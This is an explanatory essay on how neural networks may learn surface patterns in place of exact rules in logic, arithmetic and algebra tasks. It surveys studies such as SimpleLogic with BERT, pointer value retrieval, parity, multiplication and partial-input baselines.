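# Rule or surface pattern: testing what neural networks learn from symbolic reasoning tasks

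## What it means to learn a rule from symbolic data

In a symbolic task, the inputs are strings of symbols and the correct answers follow from an exact rule. In logic, the input might be "A is true. If A, then B. Is B true?", and the answer is yes. In algebra, the answer to "simplify 2(x + 3) − 6" is 2x, and in arithmetic, the answer to "find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18" is 6. The rule of a task is the function that gives the correct answer on every valid input, including inputs that nobody has written down yet. Different methods can compute the same rule. A child counting on fingers and a pocket calculator both compute the rule for addition, though the child's method only works for small numbers.

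Programmers can code such a rule directly, but a neural network has to learn it from examples. Many different functions fit the same examples, so a network can answer thousands of new problems correctly while computing something other than the rule.

### How a network reads and writes symbols

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual way of training one. The weights start out random. A program feeds the network an example from a collection called the training set, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this many times. Researchers then count how many answers the trained network gets right on the test set, a separate collection of examples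 kept out of training.

A program first cuts each formula into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and the network computes with these vectors. Another set of vectors, the unembedding, converts the network's last internal result into a score for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which the processing at one position in a sequence can use information from other positions. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare this to how an ordinary computer program looks things up in memory.

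### One logic problem, two procedures

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, worked with a family of logic problems small enough to solve by hand. Each problem has some facts, some "if A then B" rules and a query, and the answer is yes if the query follows and no if it does not. (The if-then rules are part of the input, so "conditionals" is a safer word for them here; the rule of the task is the function from whole problems to answers.) One of their examples has the facts B and C and three conditionals:

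- if A and B, then D
- if B, then E
- if B and C, then F

Forward chaining solves it by adding every fact the conditionals allow until nothing new follows. B is a fact, so E follows, and B and C are both facts, so F follows. On a second pass, the only unused conditional is the one for D, which requires A, and A is neither given nor derivable. The process stops with B, C, E and F, so the answer to "F?" is yes and the answer to "D?" is no.

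Adding a fourth conditional, "if E and F, then A", changes the answer to "D?" from no to yes. The first pass gives E and F as before, the second gives A, and the third gives D.

A simpler procedure skips the chaining and counts conditionals, answering yes if the problem has four or more and no otherwise. On "D?" it was right both times. The count carries information about the answer because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, extra facts and conditionals can never undo a proof, so problems with more conditionals tend to have more provable statements. But if the fourth conditional is replaced with "if D, then A", proving A requires D and proving D requires A, so neither can be proved and the correct answer is no. The count is still four, so the procedure still answers yes. Any procedure that uses only the count must give the two four-conditional problems the same answer, and therefore gets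 one of them wrong.

The number of conditionals is a surface pattern, a regularity in the form of the data that correlates with the answer but does not determine it. The counting procedure is a shortcut because it relies on surface patterns and is right on most test cases but wrong on valid inputs outside the test set.

A transformer can solve these problems by forward chaining, so if a trained network relies on shortcuts, the reason is not that forward chaining is beyond it. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of BERT, an early transformer language model, by hand so that successive layers carried out successive steps of forward chaining. The resulting network solved every problem of up to ten steps. This does not show whether training would find such weights.

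### What a test score measures

Write *f* for the rule and *g* for whatever function the network computes. Let *D* be the test distribution, that is, the valid inputs together with how often each kind turns up in the test. Then the expected score is

score of *g* on *D* = P(*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)), with *x* drawn from *D*.

If a problem has several correct answers, the equation means that *g*(*x*) is one of them. The score depends only on how often *D* produces inputs where *g* and *f* differ. For example, a network using a shortcut that fails on every problem of one kind and no others would score 98% on a test set where that kind makes up 2% of the problems. The same network would score 40% on a test set where it makes up 60%. Forward chaining would score 100% on both.

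A test exposes a shortcut only if it contains enough cases where the shortcut and the rule disagree. Even a large test can miss these cases. If the two disagree on one input in a thousand, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn problems has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of including no such input. If the test can't generate any input where they disagree, adding more questions won't help. A shortcut and a sound procedure with occasional slips can both score 98%, so telling them apart requires looking at where the errors fall.

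Zhang and colleagues' experiments with BERT show how large the effect can be. They used two generators, which are programs that produce the problems and answers of a synthetic dataset. The first drew facts and conditionals at random and then worked out the answers. After training on its output, BERT scored 95.5% on new six-step problems from the same generator, which is an in-distribution test. The second generator first chose which statements should be true and then drew facts and conditionals to fit. It can produce the same problems as the first, but with different frequencies. For this network, its problems were therefore an out-of-distribution test, one whose valid examples are produced or selected by a different process from the training examples. The score on six-step problems fell to 57.3%, where random guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. Errors that are equally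 likely on all problems cannot explain this drop, because the rule and the range of possible problems were the same in both tests.

### Names that carry no meaning

Some symbols, such as "+" and "3", have a meaning of their own, while others only mark a place. In logic, λx.x + 1 denotes the function that adds one to its input, and λy.y + 1 denotes the same function. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) uses this example. The x is a bound variable, which means that the λ introduces it and it has no meaning outside the expression. In "for every x, x + 0 = x", the words "for every" introduce x in the same way.

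Consistent renaming replaces each variable by a new name everywhere it occurs. Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, give an exact definition. Divide the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as variable names, and all the others, such as operators. A renaming *r* is a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself that exchanges interchangeable tokens among themselves and leaves the others alone. Apply it to every token of a problem and of its correct answer, and the result must again be a problem with its correct answer:

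*f*(*r*(*x*)) = *r*(*f*(*x*)).

A yes-or-no answer contains no names, so the condition reduces to *f*(*r*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). If the answer contains names, they change along with those in the problem. One of their examples asks for a course of events in which a holds now and b holds at the next moment. A correct answer is "a, then b, then anything". Swapping the names in the problem changes this answer to "b, then a, then anything".

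The details of the definition matter because a careless renaming produces a different problem, and a network may then be marked wrong for answering that problem correctly. Renaming both x and y to z turns x − y into z − z, which is always 0. Missing an occurrence can turn λx.x + 1 into λy.x + 1, a function that ignores its input. A new name can also collide with one already present. In λx.x + y, changing each x to y but leaving the original y alone gives λy.y + y, which doubles its input. Exchanging x and y throughout avoids the collision.

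With ten names available, a problem with three variables has 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 versions that differ only in their variable names. The rule applies to all of them in the same way. Nothing built into a standard network makes it treat them alike, because it stores a separate embedding for each name and, before training, x is as unlike y as it is unlike "+". The network needs these differences to tell the variables apart, but, as Işık and Li observe, any reliance on the identity of a name works against treating renamed versions alike.

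### What must stay the same and what must change

The rule determines how renaming and several other changes should affect the answer. The examples in the table start from the three-conditional problem above.

| Change to the problem | Example | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent renaming | Write P for B everywhere, in the query too | Same answer, with any names in it changed to match |
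| Different order of conjuncts | "If C and B, then F" for "if B and C, then F" | Same answer |
| Irrelevant addition | Add "if G, then H" | Same answer |
| Larger size | A chain of twenty conditionals | The correct answer to the larger problem |
| New combination | A, so far only a condition, appears as a conclusion | The correct answer to the new problem |

An addition is irrelevant only if it does not change the correct answer, and the tester has to check this. Adding the rule "If E and F, then A" changed the answer to "D?" from no to yes, even though the rule does not mention D.

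Changes to a problem that should not affect its answer are convenient tests because they need no answer key. If two versions of a problem have the same correct answer and the network gives different ones, at least one is wrong. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, class such cases as robustness failures, where performance looks adequate but is unstable, and list the order of information and irrelevant material among the causes. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a network that answers yes to every problem would also give the same answer when names, order or padding change.

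The last two rows are harder to pass without the rule, though "new combination" covers a wide range of difficulty. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) revives a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John", since each word has already appeared in that position. A test can therefore consist entirely of unseen sentences and require only weak systematicity. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions they never occupied in training, including inside embedded clauses.

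### The 1988 challenge and its return

Hadley's scale contributed to a debate that began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the neural networks of the day could not explain a basic fact about thought, which they called its systematicity. Anyone who speaks English and can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because one can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that English speakers can say both because the two sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.

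Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about inference. A symbolic machine can have an operation that takes anything of the form "P and Q" and writes down P. The operation works on the form, so it applies however complicated P and Q are. In a network where one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q", a connection from the first unit to P does not create one from the second. Such a network could infer P from the longer statement and fail on the shorter. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the network approach made systematic behaviour more than an accident, though they did not deny that networks could behave systematically and granted that a network might implement a symbolic system.

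The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections to this argument. Chalmers objected that it proved too much, since it would apply even to networks that implement a symbolic system. Several others pointed out that one can also program a symbolic machine to accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". On that view, neither kind of architecture guarantees systematicity without further assumptions.

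Deep learning, the training of much larger networks on much more data, reopened the dispute. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks match people in combining familiar elements in new ways when both are judged by the same empirical standards, partly because people are less systematic than assumed in the 1988 argument. They grant that small changes to an input can still alter a network's behaviour unexpectedly.

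In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-tested a transformer that Lake and Baroni had presented in 2023 as meeting the challenge. The transformer reads a few examples from an invented language, in which some words name coloured discs and others rearrange or repeat them, and then interprets a new phrase. On one type of phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green and 16% when it was yellow. It could learn a word meaning "repeat" for two to eight repetitions, the range in its training data, though accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn such a word for a single repetition or for nine. The network therefore failed on changes of name and size, the kinds of change in the table, which is evidence against its having learned the rule, whichever side is right about human minds.

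Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that good behaviour would not have settled the original question. A lookup table of every sentence in a four-sentence language behaves perfectly but doesn't explain why the language has those four. Vegner and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic internal representations, and testing for the latter requires examining the network itself. Their warning about behavioural evidence comes from animal psychology, where some animals passed a matching task meant to test whether they grasp the relation "same or different". Later experiments found that some of these animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained.

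## Why training settles on surface patterns

A network can fail to learn the rule of a task for three reasons. It may be unable to represent the rule. Several functions, including the rule, may fit the training examples equally well. Or the examples may be enough to identify the rule, but training may still not find weights that compute it. For BERT on the logic problems, the hand-set weights show that the network can represent the rule, which leaves the other two reasons.

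### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose a task has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, and the rule is to multiply them. Suppose also that x2 is +1 in every training example.

| x1 | x2 | Rule: x1·x2 | Shortcut: x1 | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

A network that ignores x2 and outputs x1 fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x2 = −1. A test set drawn the same way as the training set contains only the first two rows, so this shortcut scores 100% on it. On a test set with all four rows in equal numbers, the shortcut scores 50%.

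Each of the two missing rows could have either answer, so four functions with outputs of +1 or −1 fit the data. With 15 inputs and one of them frozen at +1, 16,384 rows are missing and 2 to the power 16,384 functions fit. All of them fit the data equally well, so what the network computes on the missing rows depends on its architecture, its starting weights and gradient descent, the usual training procedure.

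### Pointer Value Retrieval

In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) built a family of tasks around this kind of gap. In the simplest one, the input is a row of eleven digits, and the first digit, the pointer, gives the position of the answer among the other ten, counting from zero. If the pointer is 3, for example, the answer is the fifth digit in the row.

Another version arranges four images of handwritten digits in a square, with the pointer at the top left. Pointers 0 to 3 select the top right image, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. During training, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared at the top right, 4 to 6 never at the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never at the bottom right. The test used only these missing cases. Two standard image-recognition networks reached 100% on the training data but scored below chance on the test. They did worse than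 guessing because they had learned to give very low scores to answers that never went with a given pointer in training, such as 1, 2 or 3 for a pointer between 0 and 3.

Some gaps in the training data do no harm. In another version of the task, the answer is the last digit of the sum of several neighbouring digits. Zhang and colleagues removed every example in which those digits were 0 and 1, or 0, 1 and 2, in any order. Networks that fit the training data still scored 100% on the missing cases. The same combinations were missing for every pointer value, so the pointer alone carried no information about the answer.

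### What a frozen input costs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, put a number on the damage, using pointer tasks with inputs of +1 and −1. Their measure is the Boolean influence of an input, which for a rule with answers +1 and −1 is the probability that flipping this input changes the answer:

Inf_k(*f*) = P(*f*(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X* with input k flipped)), with *X* drawn uniformly from all inputs.

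In the two-input example, flipping x2 always changes the answer, so its influence is 1. In one of their own examples, which has four inputs, the answer is x2·x3 if x1 = +1 and x3·x4 if x1 = −1. Flipping x2 changes the answer only when x1 = +1, so its influence is 1/2.

Now freeze x2 at +1 during training. The product x2·x3 then always equals x3, and a network can fit the data by computing x3 in its place. Write *f*₋ₖ for the rule with input k replaced by +1. Abbe and colleagues proved that

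½ · E[(*f*(*X*) − *f*₋ₖ(*X*))²] = Inf_k(*f*).

In the example, the two functions differ when x1 = +1 and x2 = −1, which is a quarter of all inputs. They differ there by 2, so the error is ½ · ¼ · 2² = ½, which matches the formula.

The formula holds for any rule, but it predicts a network's error only if the network learns *f*₋ₖ. To check this, the group trained three architectures on a task with three pointer inputs and a majority vote over three neighbouring inputs. They froze each of the eight non-pointer inputs in turn and averaged over 40 runs. The error was close to the influence for a transformer and a plain fully connected network. For MLP-Mixer, it followed the same trend with an offset.

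### The bias towards low degree

Countless functions fit the training data, and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for why networks learn *f*₋ₖ. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, they argue that many networks end up near the minimum-degree interpolator. Any function of +1 and −1 inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, so x1·x2 has degree 2. Of all the functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree interpolator has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products. If several functions tie, the same sum is compared one degree down, and so on, until exactly one function is left.

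They illustrate this with a majority vote among three voters, which as a sum of products is ½(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3). Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is always 0 there, and adding any multiple of it leaves the fit intact. Adding x3/2 times this expression cancels the degree-3 product and leaves

½(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3).

This function still matches the majority vote on the training data. But if voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it outputs +1, so the motion passes with only one of three votes in favor.

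In one simplified model, the bias comes from the size of the weights. A random features model has one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay fixed at random values, so training adjusts only the output weights. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared output weights. With *d* inputs, representing a product of degree *k* requires this sum to be at least on the order of *d* to the power *k*. Gradient descent therefore favors lower-degree products where the data allow.

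The proof assumes that the rule depends on a fixed, small number of inputs while *d* and the number of hidden units grow without limit. It also needs a suitable activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). The bias is weaker with ReLU, a common choice. The other proofs cover two kinds of linear network with one frozen input and small starting weights. The evidence for transformers is experimental. On three rules with 15 inputs, a transformer learned functions very close to the minimum-degree ones. Every position in this transformer could use information from every other position.

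Abbe and colleagues also ran the two-input example from the table, with 14 irrelevant inputs added. This kind of transformer learned the shortcut almost exactly. In two of the eight placements they tried, a variant in which each position attends only to earlier ones, with no separate encoding of position, instead learned a roughly even blend of the shortcut and the correct product. Irrelevant inputs also affected the result. On a product of four inputs with one frozen, a transformer almost recovered the full rule when there were no other inputs, but not once a few were added. So although the data permit the error shown in the table, a given network has to be tested to find out whether it makes that error.

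The same bias may explain failures on larger problems. Suppose the rule is the product of 15 inputs and no training example contains more than six −1s. A function of degree 6 fits all such examples, so a network with this bias would favor it over the degree-15 product. In the experiment, the coefficient of the full product shrank as the limit on −1s tightened. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result, that a minimum-degree interpolator ignores every input that stayed inactive throughout training and so cannot match a rule that uses one.

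### When the data are complete and training still fails

Filling the gaps in the data does not guarantee success. The 2022 paper by Abbe and colleagues also covers the case where training and test inputs come from the same uniform distribution. The relevant quantity is noise stability. Draw a random input *X*, flip each of its entries with probability δ to get *Y*, and define

Stab_δ(*f*) = E[*f*(*X*) · *f*(*Y*)].

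For a rule that copies one input, this is 1 − 2δ, or 0.8 if δ is 0.1. For parity, the product of *n* inputs, it is (1 − 2δ)*ⁿ*, or about 0.000014 for 50 inputs at the same δ. Knowing the answer in one case then gives a learner almost no information about the answer in a similar case.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network whose random starting weights favour no input over another. The rule must give +1 and −1 equally often, and the input includes as many irrelevant entries as real ones. Training uses large batches and adds some noise to each step. For small enough δ, the error is then at least

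½ − (γ · *t* · √*E* · *A* / σ) · Stab_δ(*f*)^¼,

where γ is the step size, *t* the number of steps, *E* the number of connections, *A* a cap on the gradient and σ the noise level. An error of ½ is what a network would get by always outputting 0. Bigger networks and longer training weaken the bound, but for parity they have to grow exponentially with *n* to do so.

### Shallow substitutes for step-by-step computation

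Parity can also be described as a light switch that starts off. Each symbol in a sequence is either "toggle" or "do nothing", and the light is on at the end if the number of toggles is odd. This is a small example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. The obvious method updates the state once per symbol. A transformer has far fewer layers than a long sequence has symbols, so it cannot make these updates one after another in a single pass.

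Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track a changing state without using a separate layer for each symbol. Its layers can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so that 100 symbols need about seven rounds. For a light switch that starts in the off position, one layer can be enough to count the toggles and check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues call all such solutions shortcuts, including those that are correct on every input, but a network that learns a shortcut only in part can make errors.

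"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained transformers of up to 16 layers to predict the state of 19 automata after every symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. One automaton was parity, a light switch whose state depends on whether the number of toggles so far is odd or even. Predicting every state probably helps with parity, because the early positions are short, easy versions of the problem. If half the symbols are toggles, nearly all sequences contain between 35 and 65 of them, so a network that counts the toggles and then looks up "odd" or "even" gets almost no practice on a total of 20 or 80. Accuracy on parity fell as the share of toggles moved away from one half, and it also fell on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates a state symbol by symbol, stayed at 100%.

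A transformer that wrote out each intermediate state and gave more weight to recent tokens did too. These written steps, called a scratchpad or reasoning trace, let a shallow network spread a long computation over many passes.

### Matching fragments of earlier computations

In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a scratchpad did not enable GPT-3, a large language model, to multiply reliably beyond the problem sizes it was trained on. The researchers trained the model further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and separately on logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. Accuracy was almost perfect on problem sizes seen in training but collapsed on problems that required longer or wider computations. Training on written steps gave the same pattern. Continuing on multiplication for 420,000 training steps, long after accuracy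 on familiar sizes had levelled off, did not help either. Multiplication may differ from the light switch because the switch's next state depends only on its last state and one symbol, while long multiplication repeatedly uses digits that are far away.

Dziri and colleagues propose that the model matches fragments of computations in its training data. They represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results and counted how often each result, together with everything leading up to it, had occurred in training. Fragments from correctly solved test problems had occurred much more often than fragments from failed ones. This is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier, but the researchers had no access to the model's internals to test which explanation was right.

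Their examination of the written steps provides stronger evidence. When multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size absent from training, the model made at least one error in the working for 82.3% of its correct final answers. A model that got its answers by following the steps would seldom reach the correct answer after making an error.

Some parts of an answer don't need a long computation. For example, the last digit of 7 × 49 is 3 because 7 × 9 is 63, and the other digits don't affect it. To find such patterns in advance, the group calculated the fraction of the uncertainty about an output digit *Y* that knowing a few input digits *X* removes, (H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*)) / H(*Y*), where H is entropy. This fraction is 1 when *Y* is the last digit of a product and *X* consists of the last digits of both factors. Models learned these patterns, so they got parts of an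 answer right when the whole was wrong.

Later work traces the multiplication failure to how the model is trained and how the digits are arranged. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a transformer that did learn to multiply, using implicit chain of thought, a method that shows written steps early in training and gradually removes them. This model had learned the links between distant digits that models with standard training fail to learn. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to writing numbers in a single line. When the digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on neighbouring positions, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication.

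### Training that reveals part of the answer

Language models usually learn by next-token prediction, which means predicting each token of a training answer given the correct tokens before it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task that shows how this can affect learning.

The input describes a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one central node. It lists the connections in random order, then the centre and a goal at the end of one path. For example, with the connections 9→5, 4→7, 7→2 and 4→9, centre 4 and goal 5, the answer is the path 4, 9, 5. This is easiest to solve backwards, since 5 comes from 9 and 9 comes from 4. But a model that already has "4, 9" can find the next node by looking up where 9 leads, without considering the goal, so only the first step away from the centre requires planning.

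Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 graphs per experiment and tested on new graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly but chose a path at random on the new graphs, scoring about 50% with two paths and 20% with five. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different architecture. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Unlike the failure from a frozen input, this one shows up in an ordinary in-distribution test.

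Once the model can predict the later nodes by lookup, only the first node still provides a training signal for planning. Predicting that node correctly requires a whole chain of correct backward steps. A chain with one wrong step does no better than a guess, so training does not reward partial progress. With ten candidate operations per step and five steps, there are 100,000 chains to search. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, once the model has learned the lookup, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity.

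Reversing the answers, so that the model starts from the goal, largely solved the task. The architecture and the examples were therefore adequate, but training had failed to find the right weights. Asking the model for all nodes at once, without showing it the correct earlier nodes, also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used, while predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples. On 3-SAT, which asks for truth values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Predicting extra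 tokens is not always enough, even on star graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models predicting four tokens failed on star graphs with five paths of length five, while one trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

Reasoning traces are another way to avoid this problem, because they put the missing intermediate steps before the answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses parity with training data that mixes bare answers and full traces. After next-token training, the model's bare answers are right about half the time. Suppose 10% of its outputs are traces and these are all correct. Training again on only the correct outputs raises the share of traces to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, and a second round raises it to 31%. Rewarding correct answers thus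 makes the model write out its steps more often, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Next-token training also favoured inefficient reasoning traces over efficient ones in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), which trained models to find shortest paths using both kinds of trace, all of them correct.

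## Looking for giveaways in the data

The easiest check for shortcuts comes before any work on the network. Researchers hide something the rule needs, such as half of each problem, and train a simple model to predict the answer from the rest. If this model does much better than always giving the most common answer, the data contain a giveaway, a surface pattern strong enough to produce a good score without the rule. An even easier version reduces each problem to one number, such as its length, and counts how often each answer occurs with each value.

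### Hiding part of the problem

A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) used this kind of baseline on ten datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), and recommended it for future datasets. A model that can't see the premise can't tell whether the hypothesis follows from it, so it should do little better than guess. But in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI, a dataset with three possible answers, when it saw only the hypotheses, compared with 88.3% when it saw both sentences.

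The same thing happened with formal mathematics. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) collected about 2.2 million examples from some 11,400 proofs in HOL Light, a program that checks formal proofs. Each example pairs a conjecture, the statement to be proved, with an intermediate statement, and the task is to predict whether the intermediate statement was useful in the final proof. Half of the intermediate statements were useful, so guessing scores 50%. The group trained three kinds of model, each with and without access to the conjecture. Later that year, *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2017) also compared training with and without the conjecture, using FormulaNet, a network that reads each formula as a graph.

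| Model | Accuracy without the conjecture | Accuracy with the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71% | 71% |
| Convolutional network | 83% | 82% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 83% | 83% |
| FormulaNet | 90.0% | 90.3% |

Whether a statement is useful should depend on what one is trying to prove, yet the conjecture made almost no difference to the results. Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the data. Only 0.8% of the training statements occur both as useful for one conjecture and as useless for another. Every other statement has the same label wherever it appears, so a model that ignores the conjecture could score up to 97%. We therefore can't tell from FormulaNet's 90.3% whether it relates statements to conjectures. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that their models did no logical reasoning and only matched short runs of characters or tokens. They still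 expected such predictions to help theorem provers narrow their search. This is reasonable because a prover can benefit from knowing that some statements are rarely useful for any conjecture.

Wang and colleagues also found that much of the accuracy came from which symbols a formula contained. A version of FormulaNet that was given only the symbols, not their arrangement, scored 81.5%. Variable names were another giveaway. A simpler version of the network that kept the original names fell from 89.8% to 83.5% when the group shuffled the names in the validation formulas. The same network without the names scored 89.9% on both the original and shuffled formulas, so the first network had come to rely on the names even though it could have done equally well without them.

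### Giving away the answer in the options

With multiple-choice problems, researchers can also test a model on the answer options alone. Each puzzle in RAVEN, a visual dataset from 2019, shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and eight candidates for the gap. The rows follow rules about attributes such as shape, size and color, so solving a puzzle should require looking at the grid. But models that saw only the eight candidates scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

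The generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the correct answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a model can find the correct answer without using the grid by picking the most common value of each attribute.

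I-RAVEN, a 2021 revision, kept the puzzles but changed how the generator makes the answer options. In the simplest case, the generator picks three attributes and one alternative value for each, then uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. For example, four options are large and four small, and four are black and four grey, so no value is more common than its alternative. Models shown only the options then scored close to chance. The giveaway was an accident of the generator, and changing a few steps of the program removed it.

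### What a partial-input score can miss

A dataset can contain giveaways even if a baseline that sees only part of each example fails to find them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* built versions of a dataset with an obvious giveaway that no such baseline could find, by adding a code word to both the premise and the hypothesis. For example, if two matching code words mean "yes" and two different ones mean "no", neither word alone reveals the answer, but a model that reads both can ignore everything else. Something similar happens in real data. Giving the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI one word from the premise raised its score from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

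A baseline that succeeds shows only that a shortcut is available. A model that sees the whole problem may or may not take it. A later paper makes this point in its title, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). To find out what a particular model does, one has to change the surface pattern while keeping the rule fixed and see whether the answers change, as Wang and colleagues did with the variable names.

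### SimpleLogic and the network that solves it

In SimpleLogic, the family of logic problems that Zhang and colleagues gave to BERT, the giveaway is spread over the whole problem. They kept the family small to leave few other explanations for a failure. Each problem involves 5 to 30 statements of the form "Alice is happy", with adjectives from a fixed list of 150 whose meanings don't matter. It has at least one fact and at most four times as many conditionals as statements, and each conditional has one to three conditions. All sentences follow the same template. The depth of a provable query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof. For an unprovable query, it is how far a search must go before every possible proof has failed. Depths run from 0 to 6.

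The hand-set weights mentioned earlier show that BERT can represent the rule. With these weights, the first layer turns each conditional into a record with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a truth value and a signature that identifies the statement. Conditionals with fewer than three conditions get fillers that are always true. Facts become conditionals whose conditions are all fillers.

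Every later layer performs one step of forward chaining. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer, lets each condition look for conclusions with the same signature and copy their truth value. The copy is approximate, at least 0.8 for a statement already proved and at most 0.2 for any other. The layer then adds up the three values in a record to get *s* and computes

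10 · [ReLU(*s* − 2.3) − ReLU(*s* − 2.4)],

where ReLU(*z*) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Three true conditions add up to at least 2.4, which makes the result exactly 1, so the conclusion becomes true. With one condition unproved, *s* is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. This rounding keeps small errors from building up over the layers. A network with *n* layers can solve every problem of depth up to *n* − 2, which is ten for the 12-layer BERT and four more than SimpleLogic requires.

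### Two generators for the same problems

Drawing problems uniformly from the whole space would be useless for training. Large problems so outnumber small ones that more than 99.99% of the draws would have 30 statements and 120 conditionals. Zhang and colleagues instead used two generators that spread the problems over different sizes.

Rule-Priority (RP), where "rule" means a conditional, first picks how many statements, facts and conditionals the problem will have. It then draws the facts and conditionals at random and works out the answer.

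Label-Priority (LP) starts from the answers. It arranges the statements in layers and marks each one true or false at random. For every statement above the first layer, it adds a conditional concluding that statement, whose conditions are statements from the layer below with the same mark. LP then adds random conditionals, leaving out any that would prove a false statement, and uses true statements from the first layer as facts.

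Both generators can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. The group drew 560,000 problems from each generator, 80,000 per depth, and trained one BERT on each set. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 |
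| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 |

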